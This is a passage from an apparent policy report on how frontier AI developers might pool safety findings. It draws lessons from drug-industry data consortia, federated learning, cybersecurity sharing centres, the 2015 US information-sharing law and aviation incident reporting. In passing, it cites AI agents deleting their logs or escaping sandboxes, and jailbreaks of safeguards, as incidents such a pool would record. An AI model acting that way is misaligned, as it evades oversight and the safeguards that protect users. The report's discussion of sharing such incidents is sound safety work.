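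A registration counted against other people's claims from the day of the original filing, even though outsiders could not yet read it. If the Consortium filed in June and published in September, a company that found the SNP in July was too late to patent it. Abandoning the application would not have worked, because an application that never becomes public does not block other people's claims.

This protection delayed scientists' access to the SNPs by roughly three months. Eisenberg notes that anyone who needed a SNP sooner had to turn to the private collections that the Consortium was trying to make unnecessary. The Consortium gave its members no early access, so outsiders had little reason to complain of exclusion.

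AI developers could copy this arrangement for anything that still works once everybody has it. They might jointly pay universities to design a common format for incident reports, or software that runs and scores tests. The arrangement would suit test questions badly, because developers could train on them (a later section covers hidden tests). The patent manoeuvre has no obvious use here either, since a developer doesn't need a patent to train on a test.

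### Precompetitive for whom?

The Consortium described its products as "pre-competitive genomic databases". Alan Williamson, the Merck executive who designed the company's earlier project, had also argued that research tools are generally precompetitive for drugmakers. They compete to sell medicines, and a list of SNPs is only a starting point for developing one. A public list could also help companies win approval for drugs that suited only patients with certain variants. Such drugs would need a reliable genetic test, and members expected regulators to trust markers that any scientist could check.

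The list was Genset's product, however, so Sturdy reads the Consortium as a defensive move by large companies to keep smaller biotechnology firms from gaining power over them. Eisenberg adds that the companies praising the public domain were often the ones behind in the race, and the Consortium indeed started after several private efforts were well under way. The map was useful regardless of the companies' motives, and by 2005 even the most confident commercial rivals had conceded that they might as well release their own SNPs.

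A similar argument could arise in AI. Frontier developers may regard a basic test for biological risk as precompetitive, but some firms are paid to write such tests and attack models. A free suite funded by the largest developers would take business from these firms, as the SNP map did from Genset. The developers could reduce the damage by paying them to write the suite. Eisenberg's observation about laggards may also apply. A developer with weak tests has more to gain from a pool than one with strong tests, so the companies most eager to share may not have the most to offer.

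### A custodian for animal-test reports

Before testing a new drug on people, a company gives it to animals at several doses and examines their organs. About 35 per cent of drug projects fail because of toxicity found in these studies, according to Briggs and colleagues. Companies rarely publish results from failed projects, so a competitor may unknowingly develop a similar molecule and harm more animals to learn the same thing. Many companies could not easily consult even their own results. When eTOX began in 2010, none of its 13 member companies could determine from its records which kind of liver damage was most common in rats.

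The money came through the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry's federation. Total funding over seven years was €18.7 million, according to *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014). Bayer, Novartis and a Barcelona research foundation led the group, which eventually included 11 academic institutions and six smaller firms as well as the drug companies.

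They chose Lhasa Limited, a British not-for-profit organisation, as custodian (the project's term was "honest broker"). Lhasa had already handled confidential data for the industry, including test results on impurities that can cause mutations. It signed a separate non-disclosure agreement with each company. After a company's lawyers cleared a report, company staff or a contractor copied the results into a standard form, checked them and uploaded the confidential and non-confidential parts as separate files. Lhasa then checked the entries and added them to the database.

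Each company decided how sensitive its data were. Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, set out four tiers:

| Tier | What other members could see | Who else had access |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Chemical structure and all available data | Anyone, on request |
| Non-confidential | Chemical structure and toxicity results | Nobody outside the project |
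| Confidential | Toxicity results only | Lhasa held the structure, and model builders could use it under a secrecy agreement |
| Private | Nothing | Nobody, though the owner could use the data to check the project's models |

For example, a Bayer toxicologist might learn that an unnamed compound had damaged the livers of rats at a certain dose, but not the compound's structure or which disease its owner had hoped to treat. A chemist might be able to guess the structure from other clues, so all the partners promised not to try. Lhasa had no authority to give data away, so if outside researchers asked for some, the company that owned it made the final decision.

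Searches needed protection too, because looking up a molecule reveals a company's interest in it. The partners planned to install the finished system inside each drug company's own network, where neither Lhasa nor a competitor could see the searches. Searches of an AI incident database would be revealing in the same way. If a developer searched for cases of agents deleting their logs, whoever ran the database could guess what had just gone wrong there. Developers would reveal less by searching their own copy of the whole database than by using a search page on the custodian's website.

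### Seven years of legal clearance

Getting permission took much longer than building the database. Most companies needed their heads of research and patent departments to approve each structure or report individually. At the start, the companies counted about 10,700 eligible reports. By early 2012, more than two years in, they had identified 2,091 for sharing, and Lhasa's database held 15. They had cleared 2,904 by the end of that year, but only half the companies had contributed anything to the database. At the end of 2016 the total was above 7,500, and new reports were still coming in.

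Lawyers caused only part of the delay. Contractors also had to copy results by hand from paper and scanned pages, and by early 2012 they had finished only 106 of the 1,648 reports they had. But the eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) states that clearance delayed the use of the data. It adds that some companies contributed less than expected, and recommends that members of future projects agree at the start on what proportion of the data they will share.

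Briggs's *Big data for understanding small molecules; a case study* explains the delay persuasively. Companies often leave the decision to their legal and patent departments, which see the risks of sharing but none of the benefits, and so refuse by default. The scientists who would benefit cannot easily prove the value of a pool that is still empty. Bayer avoided this problem by creating a general permission based on the compound's status, such as whether it was on the market, abandoned, still in development or the subject of a liability claim. Staff could then classify a report without a new negotiation each time.

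An AI developer could adopt a similar rule before joining a pool, such as automatically releasing an incident record once engineers have fixed the fault and no lawsuit is pending, and sending only the remaining cases to its lawyers. Without such a rule, even a well-designed database could stay nearly empty for years, and a jailbreak report would be useless long before a procedure like eTOX's cleared it for release.

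### What the pooled reports could predict

Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* that the database held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds by December 2016. Companies had described the same injuries in different words, so specialists matched some 105,000 expressions to 7,300 standard terms. Otherwise, a search for one kind of liver damage would have missed every report that used a different name for it.

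Toxicologists used the database mainly for "read-across", which means judging a new molecule by the known effects of similar ones. If chemists suspect that one fragment of a promising molecule harms the liver, they can compare the rate of liver damage among stored compounds containing that fragment with the rate for the whole database. If the first rate is much higher, they can alter the fragment and keep the rest of the molecule. In some cases a company could compare its compound with a competitor's without testing more animals.

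The project also produced nearly 200 computer models, but most predicted something narrower than the injuries in the reports. Only 12 dealt with organ damage in living animals. Another 30 predicted the results of laboratory tests related to organ damage, and 97 covered safety pharmacology, the study of unwanted effects on the body's functions. Many of the rest covered how the body absorbs, transports and breaks down a drug.

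In 2014 eTOX had 74 models online, but Cases and colleagues acknowledged that all of them had been trained on public data and none yet used the companies' reports. The reports were hard to learn from because each company had chosen doses to suit its own compound, and because one visible injury can have several causes. Sanz and colleagues say that the partners later used both the database and public sources, but they don't separate what each contributed. The clearest benefit of eTOX is therefore that experts could look things up in the database.

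That is encouraging for an AI incident database, since engineers could use a few hundred well-described failures long before anyone could train a model to predict the next one. The custodian's hardest job may be making the descriptions comparable. One developer's "sandbox escape" might be another's "unexpected network access", and the custodian would have to decide whether they are the same kind of failure.

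When public funding ended, the project's smaller firms took over selling access. A board of users was to set fees based on a customer's size, its number of users and any new data it contributed. The discount for contributing data gives customers a small incentive not to free-ride.

### Do companies contribute only what they no longer need?

Critics of data pools suspect that members hand over old or unimportant records and keep the valuable ones. The clearance rules in eTRANSAFE, the project that followed eTOX, give some support to that view, because a company that follows them will release unimportant data first. Under the project's guidelines, companies agreed to check whether data are already public, whether they are "still of strategic interest" and whether a patent or legal conflict prevents their release (Lhasa Limited, 2022).

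Companies shared less data in eTRANSAFE than the rules suggest. The project aimed to compare animal test results with what later happened to patients, and Lhasa again held the animal data. Companies donated data faster than they did for eTOX. However, *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that halfway through the project they had classified 91 per cent of their donated data as unavailable to the other members. A 2026 review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, finds that companies are often unwilling to share their compounds, even the failed ones. A molecule that failed against one disease may turn out to treat another, which gives companies a reason to withhold it.

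eTOX itself comes out better. Sanz and colleagues compared its compounds with the companies' internal collections on more than 100 chemical properties and found that the database represented those collections well. Members disclosed the structures of 75 per cent of the compounds, although in 2012 they had expected to share only about a fifth of their data sets fully. They did not hide the bad results either. Of 1,854 compounds in four-week rat studies, 965 had affected the liver.

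This evidence comes from people who ran the project, and it does not settle whether companies held back valuable data. A compound can be chemically typical of a company's collection and still have no commercial value. Most of the studies lasted no more than four weeks, but that is weak evidence of holding back, since the organisers had asked for short studies first. On balance, the eTOX data seem to have been old but not trivial. Age matters fairly little in toxicology, because a molecule that poisoned rats in 1995 would poison them today. An AI incident from two years ago, however, may involve a model that nobody runs any more, so an AI pool would need fresher contributions to be equally useful.

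eTRANSAFE's answer to the 91 per cent was partial sharing. A company removes the structure, the compound's code names, its biological target, the disease it was meant to treat and the company's own name, and shares the rest of the study. Surprisingly much remains useful. Every study includes a control group of animals that received no drug, and their results give away nothing about the compound. Researchers can combine them into "virtual control groups" and so perhaps use fewer animals in new experiments. If a member finds a rare side effect in a redacted study, it can ask the owner for more under a private agreement. The owner can also lift the restrictions later, once the compound has lost its commercial value.

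Partial sharing seems to have helped, or at least not got in the way. In 2025, *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* reported that eTRANSAFE had shared more than 10,000 studies, although some of these may have come from the 6,500 it took over from eTOX.

Incident records would suit the same treatment, with the names of models and customers removed. Custodians in aviation, covered in a later section, work in a broadly similar way. However, AI developers should be more careful than drug companies about the private follow-up agreements. A private discussion of an incident between two competitors is the kind of meeting that worries antitrust lawyers, so the custodian should probably pass the questions and answers between them.

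### Training one model on ten companies' data

Some data are too valuable for a company to share, even in redacted form. The usual example is a drugmaker's compound library, with its records of what each molecule does in laboratory tests. MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022 and was backed by the same European initiative as eTOX, let AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and seven other companies learn from each other's libraries without seeing them.

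The method is called federated learning. The partners agree on one model and a standard way of representing molecules, and each trains a copy of the model on its own computers. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Each company sends those changes to a common system but keeps its molecules and test results. The system combines the changes into one improved model and returns it to the companies for another round of training. After many rounds, the model has learned from all the companies' libraries. According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, MELLODDY's security rule allowed the partners' servers to exchange only secure updates of this kind.

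Secrecy makes it harder to measure how well a model works. Researchers test a model on molecules that it has not seen in training. Two companies may own nearly identical molecules, and if one trains the model on its version while the other tests it on its own, the model will look better than it is. MELLODDY's partners could not guard against this by comparing their libraries and keeping similar molecules together in either the training set or the test set, because even the fact that two companies have similar molecules is confidential. They needed a way of dividing the data that each could apply separately.

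*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the companies trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements, covering over 21 million compounds and 40,000 assays (laboratory tests of what a compound does). All ten got better models than they had trained alone, but the improvement was modest. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a compound is active in an assay, their own models had scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Federated training closed about 4 per cent of the gap between those scores and 1, so a model that had scored 0.70 would have reached roughly 0.71.

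The gain was even smaller when the models had to predict a number, such as how strongly a compound acts. The companies' own models had scored only 0.3 to 0.4 on these tasks, and joint training closed about 2 per cent of the gap. It had a larger effect on the range of compounds for which the models could give a confident answer, which grew by a median of 12 per cent. That may help a chemist working on an unfamiliar kind of molecule more than a slightly better average score would.

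This is a small gain from the data of ten large companies. The gain may be small partly because each company already had a large library, so the others' data added little. Their records also did not match perfectly. Two companies may run the same assay under different conditions or record its result differently, and federated learning does not correct that. Specialists in eTOX could read the original wording and standardise it, but nobody in MELLODDY could look at another company's records to see what was wrong.

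Even so, the protection affected which data companies were willing to use. MELLODDY drew on about ten thousand times as many compounds as eTOX. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a laboratory assay costs far less than an animal study, but it suggests that the complaint about old and unimportant data applies much less when the data never leave the companies that own them.

In 2025 several drug companies began federated training of a model that predicts protein structures, which chemists use to design molecules that bind to the proteins. A related project, FAITE, deals with antibodies and other biological drugs. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, FAITE was running a pilot with five companies in spring 2026 to test whether federated learning helps. MELLODDY therefore remains the better guide to how large a gain to expect.

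Eli Lilly has taken a more commercial approach with a platform called TuneLab. Smaller companies can use some of Lilly's machine-learning tools without paying money if they let Lilly train the tools on their data. Lilly competes with these companies, owns the platform and presumably sets its terms. A frontier developer could offer its safety tools to small AI companies on the same basis. They would get protection they could not build themselves, but they would depend on a rival for it.

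Frontier developers' stores of user conversations are comparable to drug companies' compound libraries. A filter that recognises attempts to obtain instructions for a weapon would improve with examples from several companies, but none of them can hand its customers' chats to a competitor. They could instead use federated learning to train a small shared filter, each on its own conversations, and run it alongside their separate models. They would have to guard against updates that reveal something about the chats, and against a member whose bad data make the filter worse. MELLODDY's partners gained little, so the developers should also run a trial before paying for the full system. Federated learning would not suit a new jailbreak or a serious incident, because the engineers who have to repair the fault need to read what happened.

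## Cybersecurity information-sharing groups and the 2015 US law

Companies that defend computer networks have exchanged readable reports of new attacks, often with direct competitors, for more than 25 years. In the United States they do much of this through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), each serving one industry. ISAC warnings resemble red-team findings more closely than maps or toxicology reports do, because they go out of date quickly and describe attacks that may work on other members. Since 2015 a federal law has shielded this sharing from antitrust liability, so there are about ten years of evidence on how much difference such a law makes.

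### The banks' exchange

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 on threats to systems the country depends on, such as banking, electricity and telecommunications. Because private companies owned most of these systems, the directive told federal officials to encourage the owners to create a center that would gather and analyse reports of attacks, and it left the center's design to the owners. The companies set up a separate center for each industry instead of a single one. Financial firms were first, with the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999. This member-funded non-profit now serves thousands of banks, insurers and other firms in more than 70 countries.

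Members mostly share indicators, the technical traces of an attack, such as the internet address of a server that controls malicious software, the sender of a fraudulent email, or the digital fingerprint of an infected file. They also describe attackers' methods and the defences that worked. For example, if a bank discovers that an email attachment has installed spyware on a clerk's computer, it can report the attachment's fingerprint and the address to which the spyware was sending data. A second bank can then block both within minutes, perhaps before its own staff receive the email, without learning anything about the first bank's lending rates.

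Customers and regulators may hold a break-in against the bank that reports it, so FS-ISAC lets members submit reports without their names. The US government's own exchange, discussed below, also hides contributors' identities. A company must consent before other federal bodies can learn its identity, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG).

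Anonymity works better for one bank among thousands than it would for one of six AI developers. Rivals might recognise a model from its phrasing in a jailbreak transcript, or guess which company had been testing a particular kind of agent. A small AI pool would need to remove the developer's name from a report and also control who sees it.

Security teams use the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol to show recipients how far they may pass on shared information. The contributor chooses the label. The protocol began in Britain in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. The current version dates from 2022.

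| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals to whom the contributor gives it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A developer could report an unrepaired jailbreak to two named engineers at each rival under a red label, then relabel the report green after fixing its own model. The drawback of the red label is that an engineer who receives the report cannot forward it to a colleague who knows how to make the repair.

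The labels also leave a gap that matters for competition law, because they limit whom a recipient may tell but not what the recipient may do with the information. A sales team could read a report labelled green about a weakness common to a rival's products and plan a campaign around it without breaking the protocol. The carmakers in Data for Road Safety closed this gap with a contract that allows only safety uses. AI developers would need a similar clause, and they would also need to write the labels into their membership terms because the protocol has no legal force of its own.

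### The temptation to read and not write

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed the economics of ISACs in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, each firm chooses how much to spend on security and benefits from some of what the other firm has learned. With sharing, a firm can reach its old level of security for less money, so it spends less. Overall security can still improve if the shared information more than makes up for the cut. But each firm would do better by accepting the other's information and keeping its own to itself, and if both do so, neither gains anything from the agreement. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn concluded that a promise to share is not enough and that firms need some further incentive to contribute.

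Suppose six firms each hold one security finding, worth 3 units to every other firm. A firm loses 1 unit by writing up its finding for the others. If all six share, each gains 15 units from the other five findings and loses 1, for a net gain of 14. A firm that withholds its finding while the other five share still gains 15 and loses nothing. If only contributors may read the findings, the firm that withholds gains 0.

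| Choice | Other five share | Nobody else shares |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 14 | −1 |
| Withhold, pool open to all | 15 | 0 |
| Withhold, pool open only to contributors | 0 | 0 |

In the open pool, a firm does better by 1 if it withholds, whatever the others do. If all six withhold, the pool stays empty and they forgo a combined gain of 84. Restricting access to contributors makes sharing worthwhile, but only if the others share too, since a firm that contributes alone loses 1. Somebody therefore has to organise the start, for example by having all six firms sign on the same day and deposit a finding before any of them can read the others' findings.

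Now suppose that a firm loses some business whenever one of its findings improves a rival's product. A firm that shares helps five rivals, so a loss of 1 per rival reduces its gain from joining from 14 to 9, and a loss of 2 reduces it to 4. A loss of 2.8 per rival eliminates the gain (5 × 2.8 = 14), and above that the firm does better to stay out, even if it then sees none of the shared findings. The rivals also improve by reading one another's findings, but that hurts the firm whether or not it joins, so the threshold stays the same.

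The threshold is high because each rival helped also provides a finding worth 3. AI developers could therefore tolerate a fair amount of competitive harm, as long as the findings they receive are about as useful as those they give. This may not hold for a developer with a much stronger red team than its rivals. If each rival's finding is worth only 1 to that developer, it receives 5 and gives up 1, so it should leave once the competitive harm exceeds 0.8 per rival.

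A firm in the example can also satisfy the contribution rule with junk. If a worthless finding costs only 0.1 to write up, a firm that submits one while the others share honestly nets 14.9, almost as much as if it had withheld everything. A pool that requires contributions for access therefore also has to judge their quality.

### An alliance that scores its members

Four security companies, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, founded the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014. In 2017 it became an independent non-profit organisation under Michael Daniel, who had been President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. Its members sell products such as firewalls and antivirus software, often to the same customers. They pool some of their information about attacks but compete on how well their products use such information.

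The alliance initially required each member to supply at least 1,000 new samples of malicious software a day. A daily quota discourages free-riding, but members could meet it with samples of little interest. The alliance later adopted a points system, under which members must earn a minimum number of points by submitting intelligence. A submission earns more points if it includes context, such as the stage of the attack at which an indicator appeared. For example, a defender can block an internet address without any context, but knowing that attackers use it to steal passwords also helps the defender decide where to look for damage.

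Unlike FS-ISAC, the alliance tells members which of them made each submission, though it removes details of the victims. This suits security companies, which usually report attacks on their customers and look skilled for spotting them. A bank that reports an attack on itself gets no such credit. AI developers would be in both positions. A developer would look good for catching a criminal group using its model to write malware, but would be embarrassed by a jailbreak of its own safeguards. An AI pool might therefore name the developer in reports of misuse but not in reports of jailbreaks, while a custodian tallies each developer's contributions of both kinds.

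Scoring red-team findings would be harder than scoring malware. A custodian could test each jailbreak on several members' models and award points based on how many models it defeats and how serious the extracted content is. Members would then have a reason to submit attacks that work widely, which are also the ones their rivals most need. The custodian would need access to the models and enough skilled staff to run the tests.

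### Fourteen years of legal reassurance

The Justice Department accepted this sort of cooperation early. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body, asked for a business review letter on a plan to exchange information about cyber threats and security practices. The department said it did not intend to challenge the plan. The participants had promised to limit the exchange to security and not discuss prices, purchasing or future products.

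Many companies remained nervous even though the letter was public. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers were still advising clients against sharing with competitors, according to Just Security. The two agencies responded with a joint policy statement saying that antitrust law does not, and should not, block genuine exchanges about cyber threats. They said that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans, and that they would judge exchanges under the rule of reason. That October the Justice Department also cleared TruSTAR, a commercial platform on which companies would report incidents anonymously.

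None of this bound private plaintiffs. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which President Obama signed in December 2015. Under its antitrust clause, companies do not violate the antitrust laws when they exchange, or help each other with, "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act does not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. It therefore separates security information, such as a jailbreak, from competitive information, such as a release date, much as the rules on joint research do. Just Security, whose writers favour a similar law for AI, concedes that the Act may not have changed much about what companies could lawfully do, and credits it mainly with making the law clearer.

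A separate provision protects companies from other lawsuits, such as a customer's claim that a shared report violated their privacy. It covers sharing information and monitoring networks, but not operating defensive measures (WilmerHale, *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire*, 2025). Companies must first remove personal information not directly related to the threat. In return, they keep any legal privilege in what they share, and the government can make only limited use of it against them in regulatory enforcement. The Act creates no duty to share or to act on information received (Mayer Brown, 2025). It therefore removes some of the risks of contributing without changing the incentive to free-ride.

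The Act would protect only part of an AI pool. Its definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, which seems to describe jailbreaks, but the threat must be to the security of an information system. An attack that makes an AI agent leak a company's files would probably qualify. A prompt that extracts instructions for growing a pathogen probably would not, because it doesn't harm any computer. An evaluation suite seems even less likely to qualify. Daniel thinks the existing wording arguably covers much of what AI companies need, but he wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its model on another model's outputs. Writers at Just Security consider the Act inadequate for AI, so they back a separate bill, discussed in a later section.

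### A law that keeps expiring

In 2015 lawmakers worried about what the government might do with people's data, and gave the Act a ten-year life. It expired on 30 September 2025. On 12 November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), which advised companies to prepare for another lapse. An appropriations act later extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). By then it had lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the latest stopgap keeps the Act in force only until 11 December 2026.

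Hardly anyone in Congress objects to the sharing itself. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long-term renewal of the Act until Congress adopts an amendment against government pressure on social media companies. His complaint is about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials as the Act, CISA. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the two, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

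Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported in November that the House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension of the Act and the Senate version does not. Thirty-five business groups have asked negotiators to keep the House's wording. They argue that AI systems now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to be able to share information without legal doubts. Mollenkamp, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, reports that a draft AI bill released in June would also renew the Act through fiscal 2035. None of these proposals had become law as of early December 2026.

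AI developers who build a pool on a temporary exemption would face the same uncertainty. Their contract should specify what happens if the exemption lapses. For example, members could stop sending new findings directly to each other and send them through the custodian instead.

### What happened to the government's exchange

Supporters of renewal say that companies share because the law protects them. The best long-run figures on sharing come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange that the Department of Homeland Security opened in 2016 to carry out the Act. Each participant connects a server to the exchange, which passes indicators between federal agencies, companies and ISACs in near real time. The figures from 2017 onwards come from DHS OIG's 2025 report, and the number of indicators for 2016 comes from its *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity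 Act* (2020).

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | nearly 0.2 million |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

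The first five years fit the supporters' claim, as the number of participants almost tripled and indicators multiplied. But the exchange was new and would probably have grown anyway, and the White House had told federal agencies to join. By 2024 the exchange had lost about two-thirds of its 2020 participants, even though the law's protections were still in force.

Nobody can sue federal agencies under the antitrust laws, yet the number participating fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024, almost exactly as much as the number of companies and other outside participants. Officials also told the inspector general that agencies remained reluctant to put information into the collection that everyone can read. Something other than fear of antitrust suits must have been keeping agencies away. Some may have switched to receiving the data indirectly, through a shared government service or a commercial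 supplier, which the table does not count.

Individual contributors caused the swings in volume. A federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing in 2022, and the total fell by more than 90 per cent in a year. A commercial security platform joined in March 2024 and forwards indicators from its own customers. In its first year it accounted for 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million indicators.

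Even that figure overstates the number of separate indicators, since the exchange counts an indicator again when it appears in another collection. The counts are also not entirely reliable. The DHS inspector general could not validate the agency's reported increase for 2020 (*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022).

DHS OIG found that only 2 of 188 participants shared any indicators through the exchange in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018. That is roughly what we would expect from a pool open to all, based on the example of the six firms. The Act had reduced the legal risk of sharing, but contributing still took staff time, and participants received the same data whether they contributed or not.

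The data were also of limited use. In interviews for the 2020 report, 11 of 17 participants, including six of the seven private companies, complained that indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do. Some indicators were false alarms. Only five participants called the exchange effective or helpful. The program had no dedicated staff in 2017 or 2018. Its manager spent half of her time on it in the first year and a fifth in the second, which must have made it hard to check quality or help newcomers connect.

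The agency has since added a score showing participants how confident it is in an indicator, but the complaints have continued. According to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which the inspectors general of seven federal bodies produced, the Commerce Department often could not tell whether an indicator was still relevant. A Treasury security team reported receiving information weeks or months after the attackers had been active, and preferred to get its indicators through AlienVault, an outside aggregator. The private companies that answered the inspector general's latest survey found the exchange useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants it approached replied, and they may have been the more satisfied ones.

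Bouwman and colleagues' *A different cup of TI?* (2020) compared two leading paid threat-intelligence services and found almost no overlap between their indicators. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both services tracked, the overlap averaged no more than 4 per cent. Each service evidently saw only a small part of the activity, which strengthens the case for pooling. But customers cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time. An AI pool that delivered thousands of unsorted jailbreaks would waste engineers' time. A few dozen tested attacks, each with a note on which safeguards it defeats, would probably be more useful.

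### How much credit the law deserves

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, views the Act more favourably. Its *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that measures under the Act "positively contributed" to sharing, and that organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to exchange threat information. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the existence of FS-ISAC, which was 16 years old in 2015, and of the Cyber Threat Alliance. The Congressional Research Service adds that Homeland Security was developing the automated exchange under other legal powers before the Act passed.

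Still, the exchange is an incomplete test of the Act, which also protects companies that share directly with each other or through an ISAC. The inspectors general do not count that sharing, so if the Act made a bank's lawyers more willing to approve reports to FS-ISAC, the benefit would not appear in the table. Nobody seems to have measured private sharing before and after 2015 well enough to tell whether the Act increased it.

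The limited evidence suggests that the exemption did not fully reassure even the companies it covered. Ten years after it became law, the Justice Department told the inspectors general that some companies still believed sharing could raise antitrust issues. Others feared that cooperating with law enforcement would bring trouble with regulators or harm their business. Senior prosecutors who handle computer crime could not recall any case in which information shared under the Act was used as evidence. These fears seem out of proportion to the risk, but a company that never shares information cannot find out whether they are.

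If legal protection were the main reason companies share, they should have shared less during the recent lapses, though this is only a rough test. The Congressional Research Service warned that exchanges might collapse if the Act expired, but Daniel told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. His members have contracts, a common platform and an obligation to contribute, and they may have expected Congress to restore the protection quickly, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what would happen after a permanent repeal.

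Daniel did suspect that the uncertainty had discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing, or were thinking of sharing more. That is plausible because, much as in eTOX, a company's lawyers must approve a new arrangement before its engineers have seen any benefit. Most frontier developers have little experience of pooling safety findings, so legal certainty may matter more to them at the start than it now does to security companies. Legal certainty would secure their lawyers' approval, but they would still need rules on contribution and a custodian with enough staff to keep the findings useful.

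## Incident databases in aviation, road safety and AI

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). The United pilots told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

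American aviation now has two pools of safety information. Pilots and other workers send confidential reports to NASA, and airlines send flight data to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Carmakers later chose MITRE to combine some of their safety data too. AI developers have no incident pool on this scale. Governments have begun to require confidential reports, but the public learns of AI developers' failures mainly from news reports and company announcements.

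### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting program in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Pilots who wrote in would have been confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The airline pilots' union said that the FAA could not be the one to receive the reports and proposed NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA was custodian of the reports, and the FAA funded the program.

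The FAA also agreed to limit its punishments, on conditions set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A pilot who breaks a rule avoids a fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA may still record the breach. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace by mistake therefore has a good reason to report it promptly.

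Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may phone the pilot with questions, and they combine reports of the same event into one record. NASA returns the strip bearing the pilot's name as proof of filing, then removes other identifying details and destroys the original report. Anyone can search the database online, but it contains only the reports that analysts selected for detailed study. The program's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that NASA had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in its first million reports.

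By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, one for every 278 reports. Most alerts deal with ordinary defects. In 2023, for example, NASA passed on a warning about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. NASA cannot order such changes. The director also credits the reports with leading to the more famous "sterile cockpit" rule, which forbids crews to chat during critical parts of a flight.

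The number of incident reports is a poor measure of danger. Aviation incident reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and were back to 106,087 by 2023. The number also depends on how willing people are to report, so an AI developer that files twice as many incident reports as its rivals may have engineers who are more honest about incidents rather than less safe systems.

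### Flight data and benchmarks without names

Pilots can report only what they notice. In October 2007 the FAA and the airlines started a second pool, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which also uses data that aircraft record automatically. According to ASIAS, seven airlines signed up at the beginning. McCollum, in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, an article for MITRE, says that four agreed to share data and that 46 airlines, which together accounted for over 99 per cent of US airline operations, later did so.

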